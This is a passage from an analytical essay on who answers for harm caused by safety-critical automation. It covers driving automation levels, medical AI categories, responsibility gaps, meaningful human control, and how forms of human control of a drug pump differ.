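# Accountability, non-repudiation and human control of safety-critical autonomous systems

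## Automation levels, control authority and the kinds of accountability

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people. Cars, aircraft, ships, trains and many medical devices are safety-critical, and in all of them machines now do part of the work that a trained and usually licensed person once did alone. Lawmakers and professional bodies have mostly responded by keeping a human in authority over the machine. They do this partly because people can catch some of its errors, and partly because somebody must be able to answer for what it does and the evidence must show who that was. But the more of a task the machine does, the harder it is to find a person who took the action in question, and in some fields lawmakers have made a company answerable instead.

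In 2024 BMW introduced a feature for its 7 Series, available only in Germany, that drove the car by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. According to BMW Group's *Road to autonomous driving*, the driver could look away to read, write messages or stream video, but had to be ready to take over within a few seconds when prompted, for example at roadworks. Regulators call such a prompt a transition demand. While the driver is reading an email, the software controls the steering and brakes and scans the road, but she can take the wheel whenever she likes and must take it when prompted. Who answers for a crash therefore depends on when it happens. If the car hits a stopped lorry while she is reading, as the maker told her she could, it is hard to see what she did wrong, but if she has ignored a prompt, she has clearly failed to do what was required of her.

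Software can read a patient's record and draft an opioid prescription, including the dose, for a doctor to read, or only glance at, and sign. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) lets a secretary or agent prepare a prescription for a controlled drug, but the prescribing practitioner is responsible if it fails to conform to the law in all essential respects, and the pharmacist has a corresponding liability. FindLaw carries the same wording in a recent text. A neighbouring section, eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription*, also makes the practitioner responsible for proper prescribing, and the Drug Enforcement Administration instructs practitioners that they cannot delegate the signing. These rules were plainly written with human assistants in mind, but responsibility follows the signature, so using software to draft the prescription probably doesn't change who is responsible. The signature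 is also evidence that stops the doctor from falsely denying the act later, a property that security engineers call non-repudiation.

The doctor's control over whether the prescription was issued was enough to make her answerable for it, even though the software may have chosen the drug, the dose and every word on the form. The driver had comparable control over her car the whole time she was reading, but it is much less obvious that this made her answerable for anything.

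### Holding authority without operating

Control authority is the recognised power to decide, override or stop what a system does, whether or not the holder is operating it at the time. The person operating the system may not hold this authority. For example, a trainee surgeon may hold the scalpel while the consultant across the table has the authority to stop her. Operating a vehicle is also different from being inside it, since a remote driver operates a car from elsewhere and a passenger in a driverless taxi operates nothing.

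The duty to monitor is also separate from the authority to override a system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, works through the case of air traffic controllers who use software tools. Front-line controllers and their supervisors both have authority to override or ignore a recommendation and to disable a malfunctioning system. The framework lists the duty to monitor traffic and step in before an incident separately, and assigns it to the front-line controllers, each for their own sector. Supervisors follow the tools' performance and the staff's workload across several sectors over a shift, so they can have full authority over a recommendation they have never seen.

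A person can have authority over a system without being able to control it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on AI systems that write software, lists four separate things a person needs before it makes sense to hold her responsible for an outcome: authority to halt the action, access to the relevant state of the system, tools to change it, and time to intervene. The BMW driver who looks up from her email has the authority and the tools, and may have the time, but for the first second or two she lacks access because she does not know where the other cars are. The doctor has the authority, the tools and, hopefully, the time, but may have no way to find out why the software produced that dose.

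Engineers have disputed how much authority the human should keep. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that context determines whether the human should have final authority over the automation, as a common principle of human-centred design requires. Humans have limited capabilities, and changing either their authority or their responsibility affects the other.

The word "control" can be misleading. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the most widely used scale of driving automation, deliberately avoids it when describing what the driver and the machine each do. Engineers use "control" for feedback loops, while legal phrases such as "actual physical control" and "ability to control" can have distinct meanings. Saying that a driver "does not have control" may also wrongly suggest that she has lost all authority.

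### The driving levels

A standard from SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels. The level depends largely on who performs the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, managing speed, and detecting and responding to hazards. Choosing the destination and the time of travel is not part of the task. The level also depends on who acts as the fallback when the system fails or reaches its limits, which the standard treats as a separate function from the driving task.

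| Level | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding to hazards | Fallback | Conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system (one of the two each) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A user who must be ready to take over | Limited |
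| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Any road and weather a typical driver could manage |

The steps that matter most for accountability are from Level 2 to Level 3, where the human no longer has to watch the road, and from Level 3 to Level 4, where she is no longer the fallback. A Level 4 system must bring the car to a "minimal risk condition" by itself, for example by pulling onto the shoulder, switching on the hazard lamps and summoning help. Someone asleep in a Level 3 car on the motorway is therefore failing in her role as the fallback, while in a Level 4 car she would be a passenger. A Level 3 car may be able to stop in its lane if she does not respond, but its design still relies on her as the fallback.

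The user's authority also shrinks as the automation level rises. A Level 3 system disengages immediately when the user requests it, whereas a Level 4 or 5 system may delay disengagement.

Automation levels apply to features, so one car can have several, and a higher level does not mean a more capable feature. BMW sold a Level 3 feature that worked only up to 60 km/h in the same car as a Level 2 feature that worked up to 130 km/h and could change lanes to overtake. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) makes a related distinction between a machine's level of autonomy and its scope, and points out that designers often trade one for the other, because a machine with a narrower job can do more of it unaided.

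Level 3 has had mixed commercial success, partly for this reason. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that BMW would drop the feature with the car's April 2026 facelift, and that Mercedes-Benz had paused its own. BMW's system needed expensive laser sensors, cost buyers €6,000 and worked only in slow motorway traffic. Its Level 2 replacement was expected to cost about €1,450. Other makers are moving towards Level 3. Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026) reports that General Motors plans an eyes-off system for that car, and Vimal's *Volkswagen cleared for Level 3 autonomous driving trials in China* (2026) reports that Volkswagen has permission for road trials in the city of Hefei.

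The levels in the table do not determine liability. SAE International describes them as "technical rather than legal". They record the role that the manufacturer designed for the user, and no external test can measure them. A driver who fails to watch the road at Level 1 still has the role of driver. A level therefore shows what a person was supposed to be doing at a given moment, but a court would also want to know what the person did and whether anyone could reasonably have expected better.

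### The medical categories

American medicine has its own scale, but its purpose is to guide the wording of the codes with which US doctors report their services. The scale appears in an appendix on software to Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the code set that the American Medical Association maintains. A panel revised the appendix in May 2026. The association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* counts 43 codes classified under the scale, up from one in 2021, in fields such as cardiology, eye disease and insulin dosing.

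The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S* divides software into three categories by what it outputs and what role that output has in care. Assistive software presents clinically relevant data without computing a score or drawing a conclusion, and a physician or another qualified professional must interpret the data and write the report. Augmentative software derives something new from the input, such as a risk score or a classification, but others draw the conclusion. Autonomous software derives such results and also interprets them, with no physician involved during either step.

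The autonomous category has three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must decide whether to implement or reject it. Before Level II software acts, it must give a reasonable opportunity to cancel the action, for instance through an alert. Level III software starts treatment itself and continues unless a physician intervenes. The physician reviews its performance, typically over many interventions, to see whether the patient is meeting the goals of care.

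The American Medical Association applies the word "autonomous" to the act of interpretation, whoever makes the final decision. Software that picks a painkiller and a dose but does nothing until a doctor signs off therefore appears to be autonomous Level I. SAE International, by contrast, rejects the word for driving systems because even the most advanced ones follow algorithms and users' commands and do not govern themselves.

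The scales also differ at the top. A passenger in a Level 4 car has no duties while the system is driving, whereas every medical category, including Level III, involves a physician, if only to review the results later. This is partly because the medical scheme is meant for reporting what physicians do, so every category includes one. The difference therefore does not prove that medicine needs a physician at every level.

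### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People use "responsible" to mean at least four things, and much confusion about machines comes from mixing them up. *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2022) separates several of these meanings. A person can be responsible for a future task, as when Alice is responsible for transport to a picnic. A person can also be responsible for an outcome only in the sense that their action caused it. In the paper's example, taken from earlier work on causation, a child playing with a pistol kills her father. She caused his death but may not be blameworthy, because she may not have known what a pistol can do. In the prescription rule, "responsible" has another meaning, close to legal liability.

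A person is morally responsible for an outcome if it is fitting to praise or blame her for it. Most philosophers think that this requires both control and knowledge, and the child lacked knowledge. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) emphasise control in *Mind the Gaps*. They argue that a person can be involved in causing an accident without having the robust control that would make her deserve the blame. If nobody had such control, and yet blaming someone seems fitting, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

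Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The political scientist Mark Bovens treated it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, and *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) concludes from this that accountability is not simply what remains with the human after automation has taken over everything else. Saying that a person is accountable is therefore incomplete without saying to which forum. A driver may have to answer to a criminal court, a doctor to a medical board, and a controller to her employer, and these bodies ask different questions and have different powers.

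Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or be punished for it, with or without fault. Burton and colleagues describe a separate "liability gap", in which the injured person bears the loss because the machine is complex and can make decisions. An insurer can close this gap by paying the victim in full, but that does not settle whether anyone deserves blame.

Blameworthiness, accountability and liability can each exist without the other two. Suppose a passenger in a driverless taxi sees a cyclist lying in the road and suspects that the sensors have missed him, but doesn't press the stop button because she is late. She is blameworthy, but common-law countries generally impose no duty to rescue a stranger, so she is not liable, and no forum has standing to question her. (Germany and France punish failures to help, so she might also be liable there.) For accountability alone, suppose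 a parliamentary committee summons the new head of a national air traffic service to explain a failure that happened the week before she took the job. She must give an account, and the committee can damage or end her career, though she did nothing wrong and owes no damages. Liability alone is the most ordinary case. Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a car must compensate people whom it injures in operation, whether or not he was at fault. If he lends a well-maintained car to a careful friend and it injures someone, he owes compensation, which in practice his insurer pays, but nobody asks him to justify his conduct because it doesn't affect his liability.

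### Which legal forms need a person in control

Forms of legal liability differ sharply in how much they depend on an identifiable human having been in control. Victims can often receive compensation without such a person, but punishment and the loss of a licence usually require one. The details vary by country, though the outlines are fairly stable.

Criminal liability requires the most proof. For a serious offence, the prosecution must normally prove that a particular defendant committed a prohibited act with a guilty state of mind, such as intention, recklessness or gross negligence. A court cannot convict someone of dangerous driving unless that person was driving, and a Level 3 or Level 4 system puts that in doubt. Minor offences such as speeding, however, often require no guilty state of mind. Under Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a court can also convict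 a company of causing a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, if the way its senior managers ran its activities was a substantial part of the breach. The prosecution does not have to prove that any individual director was guilty. The main penalty is a fine.

Negligence is a civil claim for compensation. The claimant must show that the defendant, which can be a company, owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person, and thereby caused the harm. The failure can be far removed from the accident, as when an engineer tests braking software badly or a hospital buys a dosing tool and trains nobody to use it. The failure need not be a moral one. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver, although she was doing her best. Complex software makes negligence hard to prove because the claimant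 must identify a careless act somewhere in a long chain of design, training and operation.

An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did everything right. The employer can be liable without having controlled the act itself, but an employee must have committed a wrong. Software cannot commit one because it is not a legal person, so the doctrine covers fewer errors as automation replaces human decisions. If a hospital's dosing program makes an error and no nurse or doctor was careless, the hospital is not vicariously liable, and the patient must look for negligence by the hospital itself or a defect in the program.

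Strict product liability covers much of that gap. The maker of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the maker was. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was in control. A car can injure someone without being defective. European law sets the standard at the safety that people are entitled to expect. For design faults, many American courts instead compare the product's risks with those of a feasible alternative, which reintroduces something like a test of reasonable care. A court may also cut the damages of a driver who ignored repeated prompts to take over, so the maker of a Level 3 car has good reason to record every prompt.

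Professional discipline is separate from compensation. A medical board or an aviation authority decides whether someone may keep practising, and it can act even if nobody was harmed. A doctor who habitually signs software drafts without reading them, for example, could lose her licence. This kind of discipline applies to individuals, because they hold the licences, and it normally requires a personal failing. Poor supervision or careless delegation can be enough, even if the person wasn't operating the system when things went wrong. Regulators can also act on a company's permit, by grounding an airline or taking a robotaxi fleet off the road. That can be a severe sanction for the company, but it may leave everyone who worked there free to do the same job elsewhere.

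## The argument that accountability requires a human in control

Many people find it unsatisfactory that a machine can kill someone and leave nobody to punish, and conclude that a person should have been in control all along. Written out in steps, their reasoning is roughly this:

1. When a machine seriously harms someone, somebody should be answerable for the harm.
2. The machine itself cannot be.
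3. A person is fairly answerable only for what she could control and foresee.
4. The people who built or deployed the machine could not control or foresee its particular acts.
5. So a human must keep control of those acts.

If premises 2 to 4 are true and no human is in control, a machine can harm someone without anyone being fairly answerable for it. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow developed it for weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

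"Answerable" could mean blameworthy, accountable or liable, and a premise that is plausible in one sense can be false in another. The argument works only if the word has the same meaning throughout, and it is doubtful that any single meaning makes all four premises true.

### Whether somebody must be answerable

People who have suffered a serious harm tend to look for a culprit. Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) collects evidence that this tendency is deep-seated. Every human society punishes, and in experiments people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. The punishments they choose depend mainly on what the offender deserves, even when they claim to care more about deterrence. As robots do more work they will cause more harm, and people will want someone to suffer for it. But a robot has no guilty mind, and its programmers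 will usually have neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored the risk of it. Danaher calls the result a retribution gap, in which people want punishment but nobody deserves it. He thinks gaps in compensation are much easier to close.

This is weak support for premise 1. Danaher describes a mismatch between what people want and what justice allows, and he expressly declines to claim that the gap urgently needs filling. He also concedes that a strict believer in retribution should see no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. If lightning kills a golfer, her family may badly want someone to blame even though nobody is at fault. Danaher worries that if the desire for punishment goes unsatisfied, people may punish a programmer who did nothing wrong, or lose faith in courts that refuse to. A rule that put a human in nominal control of every machine would make wrongful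 punishment more likely, because scapegoats would be easier to find.

The ethicist Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* and denies that technology creates a responsibility gap at all. He treats responsibility as a flexible set of practices. People can ask whether an act reflects someone's character, ask for that person's reasons, or impose a sanction, and when one of these makes no sense, another usually does. Suppose an infusion pump gives a fatal overdose that nobody intended or foresaw. It may be pointless to ask whose bad character caused the overdose, but the hospital can still explain why it bought the pump, and a regulator can force the manufacturer to change the pump.

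*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) surveys this debate and calls people who think existing institutions can handle such cases "deflationists" and those who think the gap cannot be resolved "fatalists". It counts Matthias as a fatalist, but the label fits him poorly, since he ended his paper by calling for changes in moral practice and legislation. The deflationists are persuasive about most accidents. But the hospital's explanation does not show that anyone deserves blame for the death, so a person who thinks somebody must be to blame will still see a gap.

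Perhaps nobody has to be to blame, a possibility Matthias allows for. If a technician on Earth loses a remotely driven Mars rover in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost. Danaher later argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In some choices every option wrongs someone, as when two patients need the last ventilator, and the burden on whoever decides can be heavy. Delegating such a choice to a machine may lighten that burden. This argument is reasonable for true dilemmas, but it does not cover a robot that runs over a child because its software classified her as a shadow.

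Premise 1 is most plausible as a claim about accountability, because a death that nobody has to explain is much harder to accept than one for which nobody is to blame.

### Whether the machine could answer for itself

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, the legal status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. A company has no mind, but it is already a legal person that can own assets and lose a lawsuit. A robot with its own fund or insurance policy could pay victims in much the same way.

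More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter the following year, arguing that the proposal was based on an exaggerated view of what robots could do. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two legal scholars had already warned that owners could use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability. A taxi company could make each of its cars a separate legal person with €50,000 in the bank, and the family of someone killed by a car could then claim at most €50,000. Lawmakers could require proper insurance, but then the insurance would compensate victims and the personhood would add little. By October 2020 the Parliament had changed its mind and resolved that legal personality was unnecessary, because harm from these systems nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

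In some cases, no owner can be held to account. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes software agents that keep operating after their owner has died, or whose owner hides behind anonymous shell companies or a decentralised network. Giving the agent a legal status might give claimants something to sue, much as an admiralty court can arrest a ship when its owner is out of reach. This matters for agents that trade or make contracts online, but less for cars, aircraft and medical devices, which normally have a registered keeper or a licensed maker.

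A well-funded electronic person could pay compensation, but Sparrow argues that nobody could punish it. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but he thinks that none of this is punishment unless the robot suffers in a way that moves us as a human's suffering would. We would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot if we later found that it was innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, so an army would gain little by sending it to die in place of soldiers.

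Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, is more willing to find a workable sense in which people can hold machines responsible. Engineers already correct, restrict and retire machines that misbehave. But premise 2 holds for now, at least for blame and accountability. A present-day language model can produce a fluent explanation of what it did, so premise 2 would look weaker than it did in 2007 if answering only meant explaining. However, the explanation may not match the process that produced the act, and the model has no career, money or reputation of its own to lose if a court rejects the explanation.

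### What makers and commanders can control and foresee

Matthias argues that a maker passes control of a device to its user by listing in the operating manual how the device will behave. If a woman burns her house down with a candle, she is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory fits neither case. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The lift had changed its own settings to suit the traffic in the building. Its maker could not have predicted the delay, and it is hardly a defect, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

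Most cars and medical devices now in use do not learn in this way. Their makers train the software, freeze it and test that version before release, which gives them more control than Matthias allowed for. But the makers still cannot predict how a neural network will respond to every input.

Sparrow considers a more extreme case, an aircraft that for its own reasons deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. If its programmers were not negligent and disclosed the risk, he thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander who sent the aircraft is a better candidate for blame, since an artillery officer is responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this analogy for the weapons of his day. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it,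 and Sparrow thinks punishing her would be unfair. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to be responsible themselves.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers does not obviously help him. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them in combat, and the prosecution did not have to show that he controlled what any child did with a gun. Sparrow could correctly reply that Lubanga answered for using children and not for each person they killed, but that may be all a commander should have to answer for.

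*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues similarly against Sparrow that the commander had control and can fairly be blamed, because she could have left the weapon switched off. This argument is insufficient because she controlled whether the weapon ran, while premise 4 is about what it did once it was running. Whether she was wrong to switch it on depends on what she knew, or should have known, about the risk.

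Much of the dispute is about how specifically a person must foresee harm to be responsible for it. A maker may know that 97 per cent of its lifts run close to their best performance, but Matthias argues in a footnote that such a figure doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to decide who is responsible. That seems wrong, because people are often held responsible for risks they took knowingly, even if they didn't know when or how the harm would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns were a foreseeable kind of injury.

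A company that releases ten thousand driverless taxis is in a comparable position. It can estimate how many people they will injure in a year, though not whom or where, and it can decide whether to release them. So it meets premise 3 for the risk as a whole. Premise 4 is still partly right, because nobody deserves blame for a particular death that follows if releasing the taxis was reasonable.

Some philosophers think people can take on responsibility they would not otherwise bear. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever a military robot does. Politicians already do something like this. Lord Carrington resigned as British Foreign Secretary when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, although the official inquiry later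 declined to blame the government for the invasion. Agreement removes much of the unfairness that troubled Sparrow, since a general who accepted the job, with its pay and rank, cannot complain about having to answer for the robot's actions. But her agreement does not make her guilty of those actions, just as volunteering to serve her brother's prison sentence would not make her guilty of his crime.

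Others think accepting responsibility may be a duty. *The Accountability Horizon* cites Goetze's view that designers bear vicarious responsibility through "moral entanglement" with what they make. A parent whose toddler breaks a neighbour's window would be behaving badly if she said it had nothing to do with her, even though she did not break it herself. Danaher discusses a harsher version, in which senior managers would answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops. He thinks clear advance notice would make this fairer. But he also recalls General Yamashita, whom the United States executed in 1946 for atrocities by Japanese troops, although his communications had broken down and he allegedly knew nothing of them.

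In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener rejects premise 3 for one kind of responsibility. He uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and drove on. The child's parents can demand that he tell them what happened and assure them that he was taking care. Kiener argues that a person owes such an answer whenever she causes a harm that she had an obligation to guard against, even if she did everything the obligation required. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees, holding that the driver is not answerable because the accident reflects nothing about his judgement. Kiener does not claim to have proved his view, only that it best explains what the driver ought to do next, but it fits most people's reactions well.

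If Kiener is right, the word "answerable" changes meaning partway through the argument. When it means "open to blame", premise 3 is very plausible, but premise 1 is doubtful because some terrible accidents are nobody's fault. When it means "obliged to explain", premise 1 is very plausible, but premise 3 is false.

### Meaningful human control

Premise 5 also depends on what counts as control. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the campaign group Article 36 and others called for "meaningful human control", a phrase that many governments adopted before anyone had defined it well. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions that a system must meet to be under such control, both adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will. In that theory, a person controls an action if it comes from a decision-making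 process that responds to reasons and that she has accepted as her own.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts in its environment, reliably enough that its behaviour would have changed if those reasons or facts had been different. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may justifiably hold her responsible for it.

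A driverless taxi with no steering wheel might work only in one district and only in dry weather. If it stops for a warden leading children across the road, its designers and the lawmakers who wrote the traffic code would want it to do so because there are people in the way. If its software had learned to brake for the warden's fluorescent jacket instead, it would drive on when a child crossed alone, so it would fail the tracking condition even if it had never hit anyone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a similar example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. To meet the condition, the taxi has to stop for a child with no jacket in sight. It does not have to cope with every street, because its operator can keep it away from situations it handles badly. The two philosophers suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles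 that cannot safely mix with cyclists and pedestrians.

Now suppose that the operator's safety director chose the district and the weather limits. She knows from tests how the taxi handles children and poor light, and she accepts that anyone it injures may rightly hold her responsible. Tracing requires only one such person, and the taxi still meets both conditions if she is asleep at home when it hits somebody.

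The same taxi could fail with more people involved. Suppose the engineers know that it sometimes misses children in low winter sun but assume the director has dealt with the problem. The director accepts that she is responsible but believes the sensors work in any light. Nobody both knows about the problem and feels responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this pattern among programmers and military commanders and regard it as a responsibility gap. Adding a safety driver would not close the gap if she knew no more about the sensors than the director did.

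So premise 5 does not follow if "control" means that somebody steers the system or approves each act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that morally relevant control can be far from its effects in space and time. They discuss the legal scholar Roorda's argument that an autonomous weapon can remain under human control with no operator involved in the attack, provided commanders have followed NATO's procedures for choosing targets. They accept the principle but doubt that today's commanders understand the weapons well enough, and they think better training matters as much as new legal rules.

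On this account, both conditions are necessary for control, but meeting them may not be sufficient. The account also leaves open whose reasons a system should track. A passenger who is late for a flight wants the taxi to hurry, and a pedestrian wants it to slow down. The proposal for cars is that traffic rules should settle most such conflicts. This is sensible, but people must then agree on the rules before anyone can test for control. Calvert (2025) argues in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that the concept still gives engineers too little explicit guidance. He and his colleagues have tried to score how much meaningful control each person involved with an automated car can exert, including designers and regulators.

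Neither Matthias nor Sparrow drew conclusion 5 from his own premises. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons. He thought that requiring a human to approve each attack would help only until battles became too fast for human decisions, and he doubted that it would fully help even in the meantime. A fighter pilot may make the final decision to fire, but if a computer has wrongly marked a friendly aircraft as hostile on her display, it is unclear whether she is responsible for shooting it down. Matthias thought that supervision was often impossible or would defeat the purpose of the machine. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images in rural areas without a senior pathologist. He points out that if every machine could have an expert to check its diagnoses, nobody would need the machine. The Irish Times (2023) reported his later view that closing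 the gap means tackling the power of companies such as Google and Apple.

### A safer car whose victims are always paid

Imagine a driverless car that is safer than any human driver in all conditions. It still kills someone occasionally, and when it does, the maker's insurer pays the family in full within a week. One evening it kills a girl on a bicycle. Her parents receive the money and a short letter. What, if anything, is still missing?

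The parents don't know why their daughter died, whether anyone at the company has looked into it, or whether the car would do the same thing tomorrow. On Kiener's view they have a right to an answer, and a company that sends only money is treating her death as a routine expense. The company's safety director could put much of this right by visiting the parents, telling them what the sensors recorded, acknowledging that the company's car killed their daughter, and explaining what she will change. The director can do all this without having driven the car, but she needs good records and the authority to change the software or withdraw the fleet.

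Kiener worries that too many people would owe an explanation. Software engineers, testers, compliance officers and interface designers all work on an automated vehicle, and each may have helped cause the harm and had a duty to guard against it. Kiener calls this an abundance of responsibility. In practice it can feel much like a gap in responsibility, because if forty people each owe a small part of the explanation, the parents may not get one. A legislature could address this by requiring the company to name one responsible person in advance, which is roughly what Champagne and Tonkens proposed for armies.

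The lorry driver in Williams's example feels a particular sorrow at having killed a child himself, and some parents would want to know that the person who killed their daughter feels it too. A director who first heard of the crash the next morning may not feel it, and it is hard to say whether the parents lose something as a result. It is easier to judge whether blame is missing. If the car was as safe as anyone could make it and the company hid nothing, nobody did wrong and there is no blame to assign. If the company concealed a fault, there are people to blame even though none of them was driving.

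Putting a human back at the wheel would give the parents someone to confront, but more children would die, since this car is safer than any driver. The parents of those children could reasonably ask why giving someone else a driver to confront justified their own loss. Danaher makes the related point that if lawmakers set too strict a standard of liability for makers, they may delay or block cars that would reduce road deaths.

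One reply is that nobody has shown a real autonomous car to be safer than every driver in all conditions, and that a human and a machine together may be safer than either alone. That may well be true in some settings. But this argument concerns safety rather than accountability, and it would support removing the human if evidence later showed that she was making things worse.

Another reply is that different people die. The girl on the bicycle might have survived if an ordinary human had been driving, even though more people would have died overall, and it may seem unfair to sacrifice her to save them. But people already accept such trades. Frontal airbags fire in a few hundredths of a second, too fast for anyone to approve. Between 1990 and 2008 they killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes in the United States, many of them children, while saving many thousands of others. Makers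 redesigned the bags and regulators told parents to put children in the back seat, but nobody seriously proposed having a human trigger the airbags.

Sparrow argues that, regardless of the number of deaths, even an enemy soldier is owed someone who accepts responsibility for the decision to kill him, and that an army which denies him this treats him like vermin. This argument is strong in war, where killing is the purpose of the weapon, but much weaker on the road or in a hospital, where nobody has decided that anyone should die. Sparrow also accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody responsible, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes that the typical result.

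The most practical reply is that accountability itself saves lives. A company whose managers have to explain each death in public will probably test more carefully and withdraw a faulty car sooner. Danaher expects that managers who had to answer for their robots as commanders do for their troops would release the robots more cautiously and build in off switches. This is a good reason to give named people authority over the fleet and make them answer for how they use it, but it doesn't justify requiring a person to steer.

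## Approval, supervision, takeover and design as forms of human control

Besides steering a machine, a person can control it by approving each action beforehand, supervising it with the power to veto its actions, taking over on request, stopping it, or setting its limits before anyone switches it on. These forms of control require different amounts of knowledge and time, so the person can fairly be held accountable for different things under each.

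In a hypothetical case, an intensive care pump gives noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, to a woman in septic shock. A sensor connected to her artery measures the pressure, and every thirty seconds the pump adjusts the dose to keep the reading within a range her doctor chose. Too little of the drug starves her organs of blood, and too much can dangerously strain her heart. An assistant lowers her bed but leaves the sensor clamped to its pole. The sensor is now too high relative to her heart and reads too low, so the pump gives her more of the drug than she needs.

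### Five ways to control one pump

Prior approval suits acts that are rare and can wait, such as signing a prescription. Suppose the pump cannot change the dose until a nurse presses a button. To catch the error, she must know the patient's condition, the proposed change and the reading behind it, and see where the sensor is. That might take a minute, but the pump proposes 120 changes an hour, so she would soon be pressing the button without looking. If it proposed two changes a shift and waited for her, it would be fair to hold her answerable for every dose she approved, at least for mistakes she could have discovered.

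With a veto, the pump displays each change and makes it unless the nurse objects within, say, twenty seconds. She needs the same knowledge as before and must also be watching. She may do better following the trend than judging single changes, since a dose that has doubled in an hour is easier to spot than a small increase. Her silence is hard to interpret afterwards, because it could mean she agreed, wasn't paying attention or was at another bed. She can answer for changes she saw and let through, and for wandering off if watching was her job, but not for a change that took effect while she was rightly treating someone else.

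If the nurse only has to take over on request, she can leave the pump alone until an alarm tells her to set the dose by hand. She then has to find out quickly what the pump has been giving, why it has stopped adjusting and what the patient needs. This takes longer than if she had been watching, so the pump has to keep the patient safe in the meantime. She is answerable for ignoring the alarm, and for her own dosing once she has had a reasonable chance to understand the situation, but not for what the pump did earlier. Takeover on request does not help, though, when the pump cannot detect its own error. On the night of the lowered bed, there may be no alarm because low blood pressure is expected in septic shock.

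A stop button requires less knowledge than the other forms of control. A nurse who sees the patient's heart rhythm become abnormal can press it immediately without knowing the cause, but she needs to know what the pump will do next. Noradrenaline wears off within minutes, so shutting off the pump could kill the patient. A safer stop would switch the pump to a fixed dose that the doctor had set in advance. The nurse can answer for pressing the button, or for failing to press it when the danger was obvious, but the designers have to answer for what it does.

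Engineers and senior doctors can control the pump months before the patient arrives. They can cap the dose, limit how fast it may rise without a nurse's confirmation, and decide which patients the pump is suitable for. To do this, they need to know how the pump behaves across many patients and which mistakes hospital staff tend to make. They have plenty of time to test it but cannot intervene on the night. They can fairly be held accountable for the range of doses the pump can give and for errors they should have foreseen, but not as if they had chosen a particular dose at 3 a.m. If engineers knew that staff often move beds, and neither attached the sensor to the patient nor limited the rise in dose, the overdose is more their failing than the nurse's. They also chose how long the veto window lasts, when the alarm sounds and what the stop button does, so the nurse's control depends heavily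 on theirs.

### What American rules required of the human

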